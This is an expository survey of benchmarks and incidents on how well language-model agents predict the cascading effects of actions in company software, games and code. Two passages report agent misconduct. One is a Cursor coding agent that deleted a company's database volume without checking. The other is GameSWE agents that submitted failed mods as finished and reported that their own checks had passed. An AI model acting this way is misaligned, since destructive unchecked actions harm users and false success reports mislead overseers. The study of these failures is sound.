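These totals greatly overstate the real problem, though. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) looks for interactions only between features that share something in the program, such as a variable that one sets and the other reads. If each of the 4,800 rules shared data with ten others, there would be 24,000 pairs to check, which would take 400 hours at a minute each. Groups of three also matter less than their number suggests. According to *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021), it is exceedingly rare for three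 features to interact in a way that no two of them reveal. Real software may therefore contain far fewer interactions than the totals allow, but an agent still has to find out which rules share data.

### A permission change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic to and from its customers' websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases made many of those sites unreachable. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

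The change let database users see the details of some underlying tables that they could already use. Every few minutes, another program queried the database for the columns of a certain table and used the results to build a list of traits for telling bots from people. The query didn't name a database, because until then the results had covered only one. After the change, the results also included the underlying tables' columns, and the list filled up with duplicates.

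The list normally had about 60 entries. The software that routes traffic had set aside memory for 200, and when the new list exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors got error pages. Services that relied on the routing software also failed, including a check that Cloudflare's customers had to pass to log in to their dashboards. An older version of the routing software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real people.

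Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, so the program produced a good list on some runs and a bad one on others. The network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors began 23 minutes after the change, and most traffic took another three hours to recover.

Each link in this cascade is about as simple as a lever that cuts the power to a pump. The permission change was reasonable, and the limit of 200 was more than three times what the list needed. Cloudflare's engineers could have read the query and the limit beforehand, yet they didn't foresee the result. So someone can fail to predict a cascade in real software without being bad at reasoning about cascades. This matters for interpreting language models' test results.

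### World of Workflows

World of Workflows, released in January 2026, tests models on a working copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts, help articles and *incidents*, which are reported faults. The copy contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automatic procedures. A model acts on it through 108 tools, such as one that updates an incident. There are 234 tasks of four kinds:

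- In *constraint understanding*, the model reads a sequence of actions and has to identify which company policy it broke and which action broke it.
- In *task completion*, the model carries out a job, which takes 13 actions on average, without breaking a policy.
- In *action prediction*, the model sees a series of database changes and has to work out which actions caused them.
- In *audit prediction*, the model sees the actions and has to list every database change they will cause.

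Domain experts wrote ten policies, called constraints. For example, one limits each person to three active incidents at once, and another forbids giving anyone an asset (a piece of equipment) that requires a higher clearance than they hold.

One of the test's examples turns on that second constraint. When an employee receives a fourth asset, a workflow lowers their clearance. Another workflow then takes back any assets for which they no longer have clearance. With invented items and levels, it looks like this:

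| | Before | Agent assigns phone | First workflow | Second workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (needs level 1) | in stock | **assigned** | assigned | assigned |
| Employee's clearance | 3 | 3 | **2** | 2 |
| Laptop (needs level 3) | assigned | assigned | assigned | **taken back** |
| Two other assets (need level 1) | assigned | assigned | assigned | assigned |

The agent learns only that it has assigned the phone. If the next step is to give the same employee a server that needs level 3 clearance, the agent will probably do so and break the constraint, because the employee had level 3 when the agent last checked. The structure is the same as in the pumping station example, with the phone as the lever, the clearance as the power and the laptop as the dry cellar.

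The model attempted the task-completion jobs under two conditions. In the first, it saw only ordinary tool responses. In the second, it also saw an audit log of the database changes each action had caused. The table gives the share of jobs completed and the share completed without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Completed, ordinary responses | Without a violation | Completed, with log | Without a violation |
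|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

There are 50 jobs, so GPT-5.1's 2% is a single job and the differences between models in that column mean little. The gap between the share of jobs completed and the share completed safely is much larger, and it appears for every model. Some jobs were impossible to finish without a violation. The prompt asked the models to report such cases, but none of them identified one correctly.

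The experts studied the hidden rules and designed sequences of actions to trigger them, so nearly every job carries a hidden risk of breaking policy. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an agent would break policy in ordinary office work.

### Eighty-eight changes from one update

A simple action can also have many effects. In one example from the audit logs, a single update to an incident produced 88 logged changes across four tables. Ten modified existing entries and 78 created new ones. Many of the new entries were in tables that measure how long faults take to resolve, so most of the 88 changes were probably routine record-keeping. An agent predicting the new state would still have to predict them all.

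Audit prediction requires this, and answers are scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of changes the model predicted correctly divided by the number of distinct changes that it predicted or that really happened. A model that predicted 20 changes to that incident and got 15 right would score 15 ÷ (88 + 20 − 15), or 16%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 usually predicted far too few changes.

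Some errors were about format. A prediction counts only if the table, column, old value and new value all match exactly, so writing "0" where the system stores "False" earns no credit. In action prediction, the models named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the tool and all its details right only 18% to 28% of the time. They often gave a username where the tool needed an internal ID. These mistakes would matter in practice, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can follow a cascade.

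The designers concluded that the models have no internal representation of how the system changes, a weakness they call "dynamics blindness". In their view, the models judge an action by what it seems likely to do in general and choose whatever makes the immediate step succeed, without working through the later consequences. The designers also argue that text-based worlds can't reveal this weakness because their states are tiny and their rules simple.

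World of Workflows is larger than a simple simulated world, with audit logs that cover more than fifty tables, but size alone can't explain the failures. The phone example involves two rules and one employee, and would fit easily in a text adventure.

### Missing rules or missing skill

The models in World of Workflows weren't told about the workflow that lowers clearance. Their failure could mean that they can't follow a cascade, but it could equally mean that they didn't know there was one. They were in much the same position as players of the pumping-station game would be if the cellar were locked and nobody had mentioned a pump. Almost every player would flood the cellar, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason about pumps.

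*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a job in which an agent had to register six pieces of equipment at stated prices. About a second after the agent creates a record, one of the test's hidden rules replaces the price with 1.15 times the price plus $500, so a server entered at $10,500 becomes $12,575. The tool's response reports success and doesn't mention the price.

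The side effect can also change whether later steps are allowed. The same job requires the agent to transfer a tablet entered at $9,000 to an engineer who by then has three other assets. One of the ten constraints forbids transferring anything worth more than $10,000 to a person with more than two assets. The transfer would be allowed at $9,000, but the system has stored the price as $10,850, so it is forbidden. The agent could not have worked out the formula in advance by reasoning. A careful clerk might still have opened the record afterwards and noticed the wrong price, but GLM-5.3-Flash, the model in this run, never did.

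Games usually give the player more feedback than real software does. In the invented-word games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could learn what `mator subst` did because the game reported the result, while ServiceNow often reports only that the command worked. This is a real difference in what the agent can see, rather than in how well it reasons.

World of Workflows partly tests the two explanations. Its constraint understanding task keeps the actions the same and changes only the information the models get. When a sequence of actions broke a single constraint, the models identified it 10% to 20% of the time from ordinary tool responses and 70% to 80% of the time from the audit log. In these simple cases, missing information caused most of the failures.

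Across the full set, which includes sequences that break several constraints, accuracy rose from between 4% and 6% to between 24% and 42%. The models could see every relevant change but still got most sequences wrong. The logs for the harder sequences averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice as many as for the simple ones, and the designers suggest that the models lost track of details in so much text. They saw a similar problem in the task-completion jobs, where even with the log, agents didn't keep track of changes to users and incidents, and sometimes believed that a job was finished after a workflow had undone it. Cui and colleagues would call this a failure of situated awareness, which text adventures test for. So the failures that remain even with better information seem to be the ones most closely related to a skill games can measure.

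### Later runs

All the models in the January results date from 2025. Nair and colleagues repeated the audit-prediction tasks in May 2026 with some newer models. In their run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 23%, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 about 24%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 20%, averaged over sequences of one to five actions. The newer models had no clear advantage, which would be expected if the main obstacle was rules they had never seen.

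Nair and colleagues read the Claude results differently. They infer that the two newer Claude models' errors on World of Workflows come from limited reasoning rather than missing information, because the models scored about the same there without the rules as on the team's own test, *CascadeBench*, which supplies them. The inference is weak because the tests also differ in their data. CascadeBench uses invented tables, while World of Workflows uses real ServiceNow tables that a model may remember from its training text, and that advantage could make up for the missing rules. Both models also improved on World of Workflows when they could look up the rules.

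In October 2026, Gao and colleagues ran four newer models (GPT-5.6-Terra, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on 20 of the 50 task-completion jobs. Working as plain agents, the models completed between 40% and 55% of the jobs, and between 20% and 35% without a violation. The January models had completed between 2% and 8% without a violation when they saw only tool responses. This looks like a large improvement, but each October figure comes from a single run of 20 jobs, so one job changes it by five percentage points.

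Refusals may account for part of it. Three categories of job are impossible to complete safely, and a model gets full credit for saying so. If these are three of the test's ten job types, they make up six of the 20 jobs, and an agent that refused every job outright would score 30%. That would match or beat all four January models, even when they had the full log.

The newer models finish more jobs, but the share of jobs they completed but broke a hidden rule in has changed much less. It was between 18% and 32% in January with ordinary responses, and between 20% and 25% in October. When the software around the models had learned those rules beforehand, the same four models completed between 65% and 80% of the jobs safely.

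## The case that reasoning carries over but the rules must be looked up

Supporters of the third position agree with the defenders of games that working out consequences from known rules is a general skill. They also agree with the skeptics that each real system has its own rules, which an agent can't learn by practicing elsewhere. In their view, an agent that reasons well still has to read the configuration, inspect the code or run a test before it acts.

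A hidden rule in World of Workflows illustrates this argument. The rule raised the price of a tablet from $9,000 to $10,850, and an agent that had read it would have needed only one multiplication and one addition to see that company policy would forbid the later transfer.

### Adding the configuration to the transition rule

Nair and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, write the transition rule for company software like this:

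*s*<sub>t+1</sub> ~ *P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *c*)

The current state *s*<sub>t</sub>, the action *a*<sub>t</sub> and the *configuration* *c* together determine how likely each possible next state is. (In TextWorld's notation, *c* stood for the player's command. Here it means everything a customer has set up, including business rules, workflows, approval policies, response-time targets and access permissions.)

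A game's formula can leave out *c* because the designer fixed the rules before play began. On ServiceNow, *c* differs between customers and changes whenever an administrator edits a rule, so what a model learned from past actions may no longer hold.

An agent that doesn't know *c* can only average over the configurations it might be facing:

*P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *P*(*c* | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) × *P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *c*)

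Suppose raising an incident's priority sends a text message to the engineer on call at 60% of companies and does nothing further at the other 40%. A model trained on records from thousands of companies could learn those percentages exactly, but if it always predicted the text message, it would be wrong at 40% of companies. Reading one business rule at a given company would help the model predict what happens there, while more data of the same kind or more careful reasoning would not.

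ServiceNow stores its rules as records that an agent can query if it has permission, so one could also treat *c* as part of the state. The platform's engine, which runs the rules, would then be the fixed transition rule, and a business rule would be one more fact that the agent hasn't seen yet. Looking it up would be like walking back several rooms in a game to check for a blue key. So the formula alone isn't enough to determine whether company software is a different kind of system from a game, or the same kind but much larger and with less of it visible to the agent.

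### How CascadeBench works

CascadeBench, which Nair and colleagues released in May 2026, tests how well models predict a cascade when they are given the rules and when they are not. A language model invents an area of business, such as buying from suppliers, and designs up to ten database tables for it. The tables don't overlap with ServiceNow's, so the models under test can't rely on having read about them. The language model then writes three to seven business rules that a single action sets off. In some examples every rule responds to the original action, while in others a rule responds to a change that an earlier rule made.

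The company is invented, but the answers come from a live ServiceNow system. The software installs the tables and rules there, performs the action, records every field that changes and which rule changed it, and then resets the system for the next example. The model under test has to list the changes, and any field it leaves out counts as a prediction of no change.

Nair and colleagues divide the changes into three tiers:

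- *Tier 1* changes follow from the database's own definitions. For example, a new user account is active by default.
- *Tier 2* changes follow from business rules. Giving an incident the highest priority might assign it to someone, start a timer and create an escalation record.
- *Tier 3* changes also depend on how the engine runs the rules, which the configuration may not reveal. CascadeBench includes cases where two rules write different values to the same field, but it doesn't separately measure timing accidents like the one at AWS.

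They compared three methods. The simplest is prompting, in which an unmodified model reads the state and the action and makes its prediction. In one version, the prompt also contains exactly the relevant business rules.

The second method is *fine-tuning*, or training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. It produces a world model much like those other researchers have trained on text games. The examples came from *Enterprise Gym*, a set of 64 invented companies in six industries, again running on the real platform. The companies' rules come from a catalogue of 1,596 patterns, and the set contains 27,243 recorded transitions.

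In the third method, the model looks up the rules at run time. It starts without them but has a tool that can query the ServiceNow system up to 15 times. It typically reads the business rules for a table, the record's current contents, and the values each field allows. It never performs the action, so the results measure what an agent gains from reading rules but not what it might gain from running tests.

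### Scores with and without the rules

Each score is an intersection over union (IoU) multiplied by 100. A prediction counts as correct only if it has the right table, field and value.

| Model | No rules | Looks up rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |

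Supplying the rules roughly quadruples the scores, and letting the models look them up closes about 70% of the gap between having no rules and having all of them. The models, actions and scoring are the same in every column, so this is much stronger evidence for the third position than a comparison between two different tests would be.

Nair and colleagues also broke down the results by tier for 37 examples:

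| | No rules | Looks up rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 56–58 | 63–66 | 63–68 |
| Tier 2 | 0–4 | 62–65 | 64–69 |
| Tier 3 | 0 | 47–55 | 56–60 |

These scores are higher because in the first two rows the model gets credit for naming the right table and field, even if the value is wrong. The third row requires the right value, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Without the rules, models can predict most first-tier changes but almost none in the second tier, where the indirect effects are. With the rules, they do about as well on the second tier as on the first.

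### Mistakes that remain when the rules are known

IoU penalizes wrong predictions as well as missed changes, so a model that scores 40 can have found more than 40% of the changes. If 100 changes happened and the model predicted 100, it would need about 57 correct to score 40, since 57 ÷ (100 + 100 − 57) is 0.40. That is still poor for a model that was given every relevant rule and no irrelevant ones.

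When the scoring ignores the new values of fields, the four models' scores rise from about 40 to about 60. So the models often predicted correctly that a field would change but got its new value wrong.

Nair and colleagues went through two examples by hand. In one, an agent marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, and six rules then update purchase orders, approval requests and payments. The model predicted 22 changes and got 15 right, but 44 changes happened. In the other example, it found 14 of 48 changes.

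The model often missed changes that came from creating a record. When a rule creates a payment, the system fills in many fields at once, so missing one payment can mean missing 7 to 12 changes. The model also tended to apply a rule to only one record per table. If a rule goes through every line of an invoice, the model might update only one line. It did worse on rules later in a cascade. A missing rule can't explain any of these mistakes, though two examples are too few to show how common each one is.

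These results make it harder to say that the reasoning simply carries over. A player in the pumping station has to apply the rule "when the power goes off, the pump stops" once, to one pump. A business rule may be a short program that repeats a step for every matching record, and following it means tracing that program step by step. A model that is good at the first task could be unreliable at the second.

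### What fine-tuning taught the models

Nair and colleagues found that fine-tuned models scored much lower on CascadeBench than on held-out examples similar to their training data. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 91.6 on the held-out examples and 41.3 on CascadeBench. Another open model, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 82.0 and 40.5.

The models had the rules in both tests, so missing rules don't explain the fall. The training must have taught Gemma something specific to companies built from the Enterprise Gym catalogue, such as which fields usually change together. If it had mostly taught Gemma to follow rules, more of the benefit should have carried over to new tables. On CascadeBench, the original Gemma scored 38.0 with the rules supplied, so fine-tuning added only about three points there.

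Results for other models were more favourable. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-27B's CascadeBench score from 40.4 to 50.9, the highest of any model in the study. With three fine-tuned models and such different gains, it's hard to say what this training does in general.

Looking up the rules also takes skill. When the fine-tuned Gemma had to find the rules itself, it scored 12.5, hardly better than its 12.2 with no rules. Nair and colleagues report that open models of this size use the query tool unreliably, so for some of them fine-tuning works better than looking up the rules.

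Nair and colleagues conclude in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that agents should discover the rules at run time rather than rely on fixed world models. In their longer paper, they say more cautiously that looking up rules complements training. The results fit this claim better, since the highest score came from a fine-tuned model that also had the rules in its prompt.

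### When the rules are hard to find or read

CascadeBench examples have at most seven rules, while the ServiceNow copy in World of Workflows has more than 4,000. Nair and colleagues also tried the look-up method there. For predictions about a single action, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32 to 44 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40 to 45. GPT-5 gained only two or three points, and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing. Those models' training data may already have included information about ServiceNow's standard tables, leaving less to gain. They may also have failed to find the right rule among thousands within 15 queries. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but its results show that large gains on CascadeBench don't reliably predict gains on a full-sized system.

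The agent also needs permission to read the rules. Companies often restrict access to their configuration, and an agent without access has to guess. Even a rule the agent can read may involve a system outside the platform, for example by sending an order to a supplier.

All these results come from ServiceNow's platform, and the company's own researchers did most of the work. ServiceNow keeps its automatic logic in tables that an agent can search, which suits this method unusually well. It may do much worse where no table lists the rules. In the renamed-column example, the corresponding facts are split between a query in someone else's repository and a file name in a settings screen.

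### Whether agents that look first do better

CascadeBench measures predictions, so it doesn't show whether agents do better work when they investigate first. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in Roblox Studio, the program for building Roblox games. It is real development software, with scripts and objects that depend on one another. Thirteen models attempted each of 84 tasks 16 times, and the best solved 51.7% of the tasks on a single attempt.

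In one task, the agent has to make every light in a school start switched on. The request doesn't mention that the lights are in eight folders, that each folder has its own on/off setting, or that scripts for the wall switches read those settings, so the agent has to find this out by looking. Some models never passed this task and others always did.

Roblox's researchers gave the agents separate tools for inspecting and changing things, so they could check which objects in a human-written solution an agent had inspected before first changing them. They compared different attempts by the same model at the same task, which largely removes the effect of some models being better than others.

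On tasks that only involved changing objects in the scene, attempts that inspected all the relevant objects first passed 13.4 percentage points more often than attempts that inspected none. On tasks that only involved writing scripts, the difference was 9.8 points. Where the solution depended on existing scripts, reading them all before editing was associated with a pass rate 17.8 points higher. The estimates are rough, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 points.

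Allowing for the number of tool calls reduced the 13.4-point difference only to 12.6, so doing more of everything explains little of the advantage of agents that look at the right things. For scripts, the number of objects an agent inspected predicted little once Turkel and colleagues accounted for whether those objects were relevant. For scene changes, they couldn't separate the effect of the number of objects from that of their relevance.

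The comparison can't show that inspecting the relevant objects caused the success. If the model happened to understand a request well, it might both inspect the right objects and change them correctly. Testing this would require an experiment in which some agents have to inspect the relevant objects and others can't. The two main comparisons also cover only 37 of the 84 tasks, because Turkel and colleagues had not listed the relevant objects for every task and left out tasks that needed both kinds of work.

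A similar pattern appears in simple simulated worlds. Turkel and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which exploration errors almost perfectly predicted which of 13 models succeeded in partially observable grid worlds. But because the study compared different models, those that explored better may simply have been better overall.

### Finding the right file and still failing

Evidence from ordinary software projects points the same way. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents to fix 500 real bugs. Agents that read more before their first edit fixed more bugs (correlation 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps checking their work (correlation 0.50). These comparisons are also between agents, so the higher fix rates may come from better models rather than from these habits.

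Twelve of the bugs needed only a small change to one file, yet none of the 19 agents fixed any of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' attempts and found that the agents had opened the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution setting for display. It also saved the doubled number with the chart, so the setting doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800. The agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the chart. The agent had read the file containing all the relevant information, but it chose the wrong step in the chain of causes to change.

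The models in this study were no newer than Claude Opus 4.5, so later models may well fix some of the 12. The failure still matters for the third position because these agents had no rule left to look up.

### What an agent learns from its own tests

Running a test can reveal an effect that an agent wouldn't have found by reading, but only if the test covers the affected part of the system. The developer who renamed the `region` column might test the new web form and see that it works. That result would be accurate, but the test wouldn't cover the nightly report. The developer wouldn't know to test the report because they didn't know it used the column.

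The amount of testing is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that, when agents wrote new tests, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on problems they failed to solve and 4.82 times on those they solved. Harder problems probably lead to more attempts, so this doesn't mean testing is harmful. But an agent can run its own tests repeatedly without discovering that they check the wrong thing.

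Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had agents make chains of 20 changes to real Python projects, with each change building on the last. The agents could run the code and write tests, and they treated a change as finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. When models had to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

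A small amount of outside information helped more. After each failed change, the agents were told only that it had failed, and they got one chance to repair it. The share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. The failure notice came from hidden tests that covered behaviour the agents' own tests had missed.

### When an action cannot be undone

The main objection to the third position is that looking and testing help least where mistakes are most serious. Some effects appear only when the system runs. To discover them, an agent needs a safe copy of the system or a reliable way to undo its actions, and it may have neither.

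*GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under the first of these restrictions. The agents repaired or wrote *mods* (add-ons for released games such as Minecraft). They could read the code and some documentation but couldn't run the game. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 69.0% of the tasks. Across all seven models, the agents submitted 70% of their failed attempts as finished work, and in at least 31% they reported that their own checks had passed.

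Many of the failed mods used functions that the game didn't provide. Others contained the right logic but never connected it to events such as a player's death or a server restart. Some of these mistakes would probably have been obvious within minutes of starting the game. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with a running copy available, so we don't know how much it would have helped.

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job for a company called PocketOS in April 2026. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. When it ran into an obstacle, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, without checking first, and the company lost its database.

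Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation. A model's later account is weak evidence of why it acted. But at least one of the rules was documented. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another deletion that month, a Railway employee pointed out that the documentation already described this command as permanent.

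The incident supports the third position in two ways. First, the agent could have read the rule about permanence, and it would have been hard to guess. Railway explains that users had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume on its website, while a deletion sent directly from a program took effect immediately. Second, Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to both methods, so an agent that had memorized the old rule would now be wrong.

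Learning by experiment can be dangerous in real software, though it did no harm with the crank in the ten-room dungeon. If an agent runs a permanent deletion to find out what the command does, it has already caused the damage by the time it learns. Experimenting in staging is safe only if staging shares nothing with the live system, and the agent has to establish that first.

According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026) in *Can You Undo It?*, a change can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold: someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They reviewed 536 tools that agents use and judged that 203 change something. Their draft labels put 115 of the 203 in the least reversible class. These labels are uncertain, since one of the two researchers later reviewed a sample with an AI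 assistant's help and agreed with only about half of the labels in it.

Restoring an old copy can also have side effects. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring an earlier version of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. Few agent systems offer any way to undo actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a means of reversal in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, and ways to reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments, were rarer still.

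In the renamed-column example, the developer could change `sales_region` back to `region` in a few seconds, and the next nightly report would work. But by then the supplier might already have shipped the wrong stock.

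## How accuracy falls as the effects of an action spread

A model that can predict one change may still fail when a single action causes twenty. A push in Sokoban moves a box and the player, while one update to a company record can change dozens of fields, so good scores on small puzzles may not carry over to real software. Researchers measure the spread of effects by counting the links between the action and a change, counting the changes, or checking whether the things that change are named in the action. Accuracy tends to fall as the spread increases on each measure, but partly for other reasons.

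### Indirect effects in the blocks world

Handa and colleagues built ActionReasoningBench from eight planning-competition domains, which they described in English. They added rules that make some facts depend on others, creating a small-scale version of the ramification problem, in which actions have indirect effects. In the blocks domain, for example, a block is stable only if it is on the table and clear (with nothing on it). Another rule allows a block to be painted only if it is stable and the hand is empty.

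In one question, block 3 sits on block 7, which sits on block 6, and the hand lifts block 3. The model has to list everything that is now true or false of block 7. Block 7 now has nothing on top of it, so it is clear, but it is not on the table, so it is not stable and cannot be painted.

On questions like this, which need a full written answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o got none right, and its reasoning model o1-preview got 18.4%. Judging from the published standard errors, o1-preview answered only about 38 of these questions and got seven right. GPT-4o did better when it only had to answer true or false, scoring 81% after one action and 57% after ten or more. Guessing would score about 50%.

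Without the added rules, GPT-4o scored between 73% and 88% on the same types of written question about a single action. Handa and colleagues found that its answers often left out the added properties, although the prompt defined them. They suspect that GPT-4o had seen the original domains in training and relied on the effects it had memorized. If so, its score of zero with the added rules partly reflects memorization and is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o could follow a chain of effects.

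Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, examined the mistakes that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 made on this test and two similar ones. Most of the types they describe match old problems in logic:

- *Frame problem.* The models changed objects that had nothing to do with the action, or failed to update objects that did.
- *Ramification problem.* After someone moved a block from the top of another block to the table, a model noted that the moved block was clear but missed that the block underneath was now clear too.
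- *Qualification problem.* This is the difficulty of listing everything that must hold before an action can work. The models ignored conditions in the prompt or invented new ones.

The models also misread starting positions. For example, they recorded that a crate was on a pallet but not that the pallet was therefore occupied.

To address this, Wu and Liu made a separate request for each action and had the model write out the whole state every time. In a transport domain called Mystery, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%. Worked examples alone had raised it only to 52.2%. In a grid domain, however, GPT-4o's score for describing the full state fell from 80% to 53%. The gains still suggest that these models often knew the rules well enough but lost track of the state.

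Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in ActionReasoningBench's answer key. They corrected the ones they noticed but did not have time to check every question. The 2024 scores show that models of that period often missed indirect effects, but the scores are a poor estimate of how often, because there were so few questions and the key was unreliable.

### Predicting changes with the code in view

Newer models still have trouble even when they are given all the relevant information. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on small simulated business systems, such as one that manages mutual funds and one that checks phone logins. Each model received the complete state, the action, and the program code that carries it out. It then had to list every resulting change, and a single error made the whole answer count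 as wrong.

| Changes the action causes | Items exactly right, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

Scores fall a long way but not steadily, because the number of changes is only a rough measure of difficulty. One action blocks ten consecutive days in a property's calendar. All six models in that comparison predicted the ten changes correctly, since every entry follows the same pattern. Another action checks a one-time password and makes five changes to three different objects. No model could have known one of the five, the exact time of the check, but only Qwen3.5 got the other four right.

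These models answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning turned on, scores on the items that changed something were still only 19% to 25%.

The models were much better at predicting the tool's return message than the new state. When an action caused three or more changes and a model got the new state wrong, four of the seven models still predicted the message correctly 50% to 64% of the time. So a model may correctly predict the database's message that a column has been renamed but be wrong about what else has changed.

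To predict a new state, a model must identify what will change and work out the new values. *ScratchWorld* (2026) tests both on small programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for children. With the program hidden, most of the seven models failed to pick the right fields, and even the strongest made mistakes with the values. Kimi-K3 was second best at predicting changes, but it was right in only 46% of the cases where nothing changed, because it predicted changes that never happened. A developer who asked such a model about the `region` column might get a warning about the nightly report, along with many warnings about unaffected programs.

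### GlobeBench

The largest test of this question is *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), which has 1,632 items: 526 from code, 381 from company software, 334 from games, 198 from mathematics and science, and 193 from dialogue. In each item, the model reads a history of actions and responses, then predicts the response to one final action. The correct answers come from executing that action.

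Of the 20 models, GPT-6 Astra did best with 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. All 20 models failed on 631 of the items. The researchers work for Patronus AI, which sells its own world model and so has some interest in showing that general models do this badly. Its model came 19th, with 5.21%.

Saban and colleagues labelled nearly every item with its *impact radius*, which describes how far the action's changes reach:

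- At L0, nothing changes. Reading a gauge in the pumping station would be L0.
- At L1, the action changes one thing, which it names.
- At L2, it changes two or more things, all of which it names.
- At L3, it changes at least one thing it does not name. Pulling the lever would be L3, since the command mentions only the lever and the pump stops as well.

They also recorded *reach-back*, the number of turns between the final action and the earlier event that determines the answer. In one game, the player reached a crafting limit, then tried to craft another item eleven turns later. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that this would work, which was reasonable given the command alone, but the attempt failed.

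| Impact radius | Items | Mean of 20 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: nothing changes | 552 | 43.49% | 76.45% |
| L1: one named thing | 33 | 27.12% | 48.48% |
| L2: several named things | 59 | 27.54% | 45.76% |
| L3: unnamed things too | 977 | 5.10% | 34.29% |

Every model scored lowest at L3. GPT-6 Astra produced a third of the correct answers there, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 8.39%. Accuracy also fell from 42.3% when the deciding event was at most 40 turns back to 11.4% when it was further back.

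Four Claude models refused many items, mostly because Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks blocked the requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Every refusal counted as a failure, so the four models' overall scores are hard to compare with the rest. The refusals barely affect the result at L3, where the mean would be 5.2% without these models.

### What the hardest items ask for

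The drop to 5.10% may not show that models cannot predict effects on things the action doesn't name. Saban and colleagues measured the radius directly, by comparing the state before and after the action, for only 24 of the 977 L3 items. They labeled the other 953 based on how they had built them, and the two groups have very different scores.

| Impact radius | Mean score, radius measured | Mean score, radius assigned |
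|---|---|---|
| L0 | 43.5% (552 items) | no items |
| L1 | 49.2% (18 items) | 0.7% (15 items) |
| L2 | 36.9% (44 items) | 0% (15 items) |
| L3 | 51.9% (24 items) | 3.9% (953 items) |

Among the items whose radius the researchers measured, accuracy does not fall steadily as the radius grows, and the L3 items score highest. Twenty-four items are enough to show that the 5.10% comes from the other 953, though too few to prove that unnamed effects are easy. Most of those 953 items (945) are long, computer-generated *audits*. An audit has a history of hundreds of turns, and its final action requires a long answer that depends on many of those turns.

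Other comparisons also suggest that the drop in accuracy comes from the audits. Among items where nothing changes, the answer was no harder to predict when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back. The difference between short and long reach-back also disappears among items built from the same template, although the longest audits have no short counterparts to compare with. On 32 short items written specifically to test side effects, the models averaged 38.28%, and GPT-6 Astra got 26 right.

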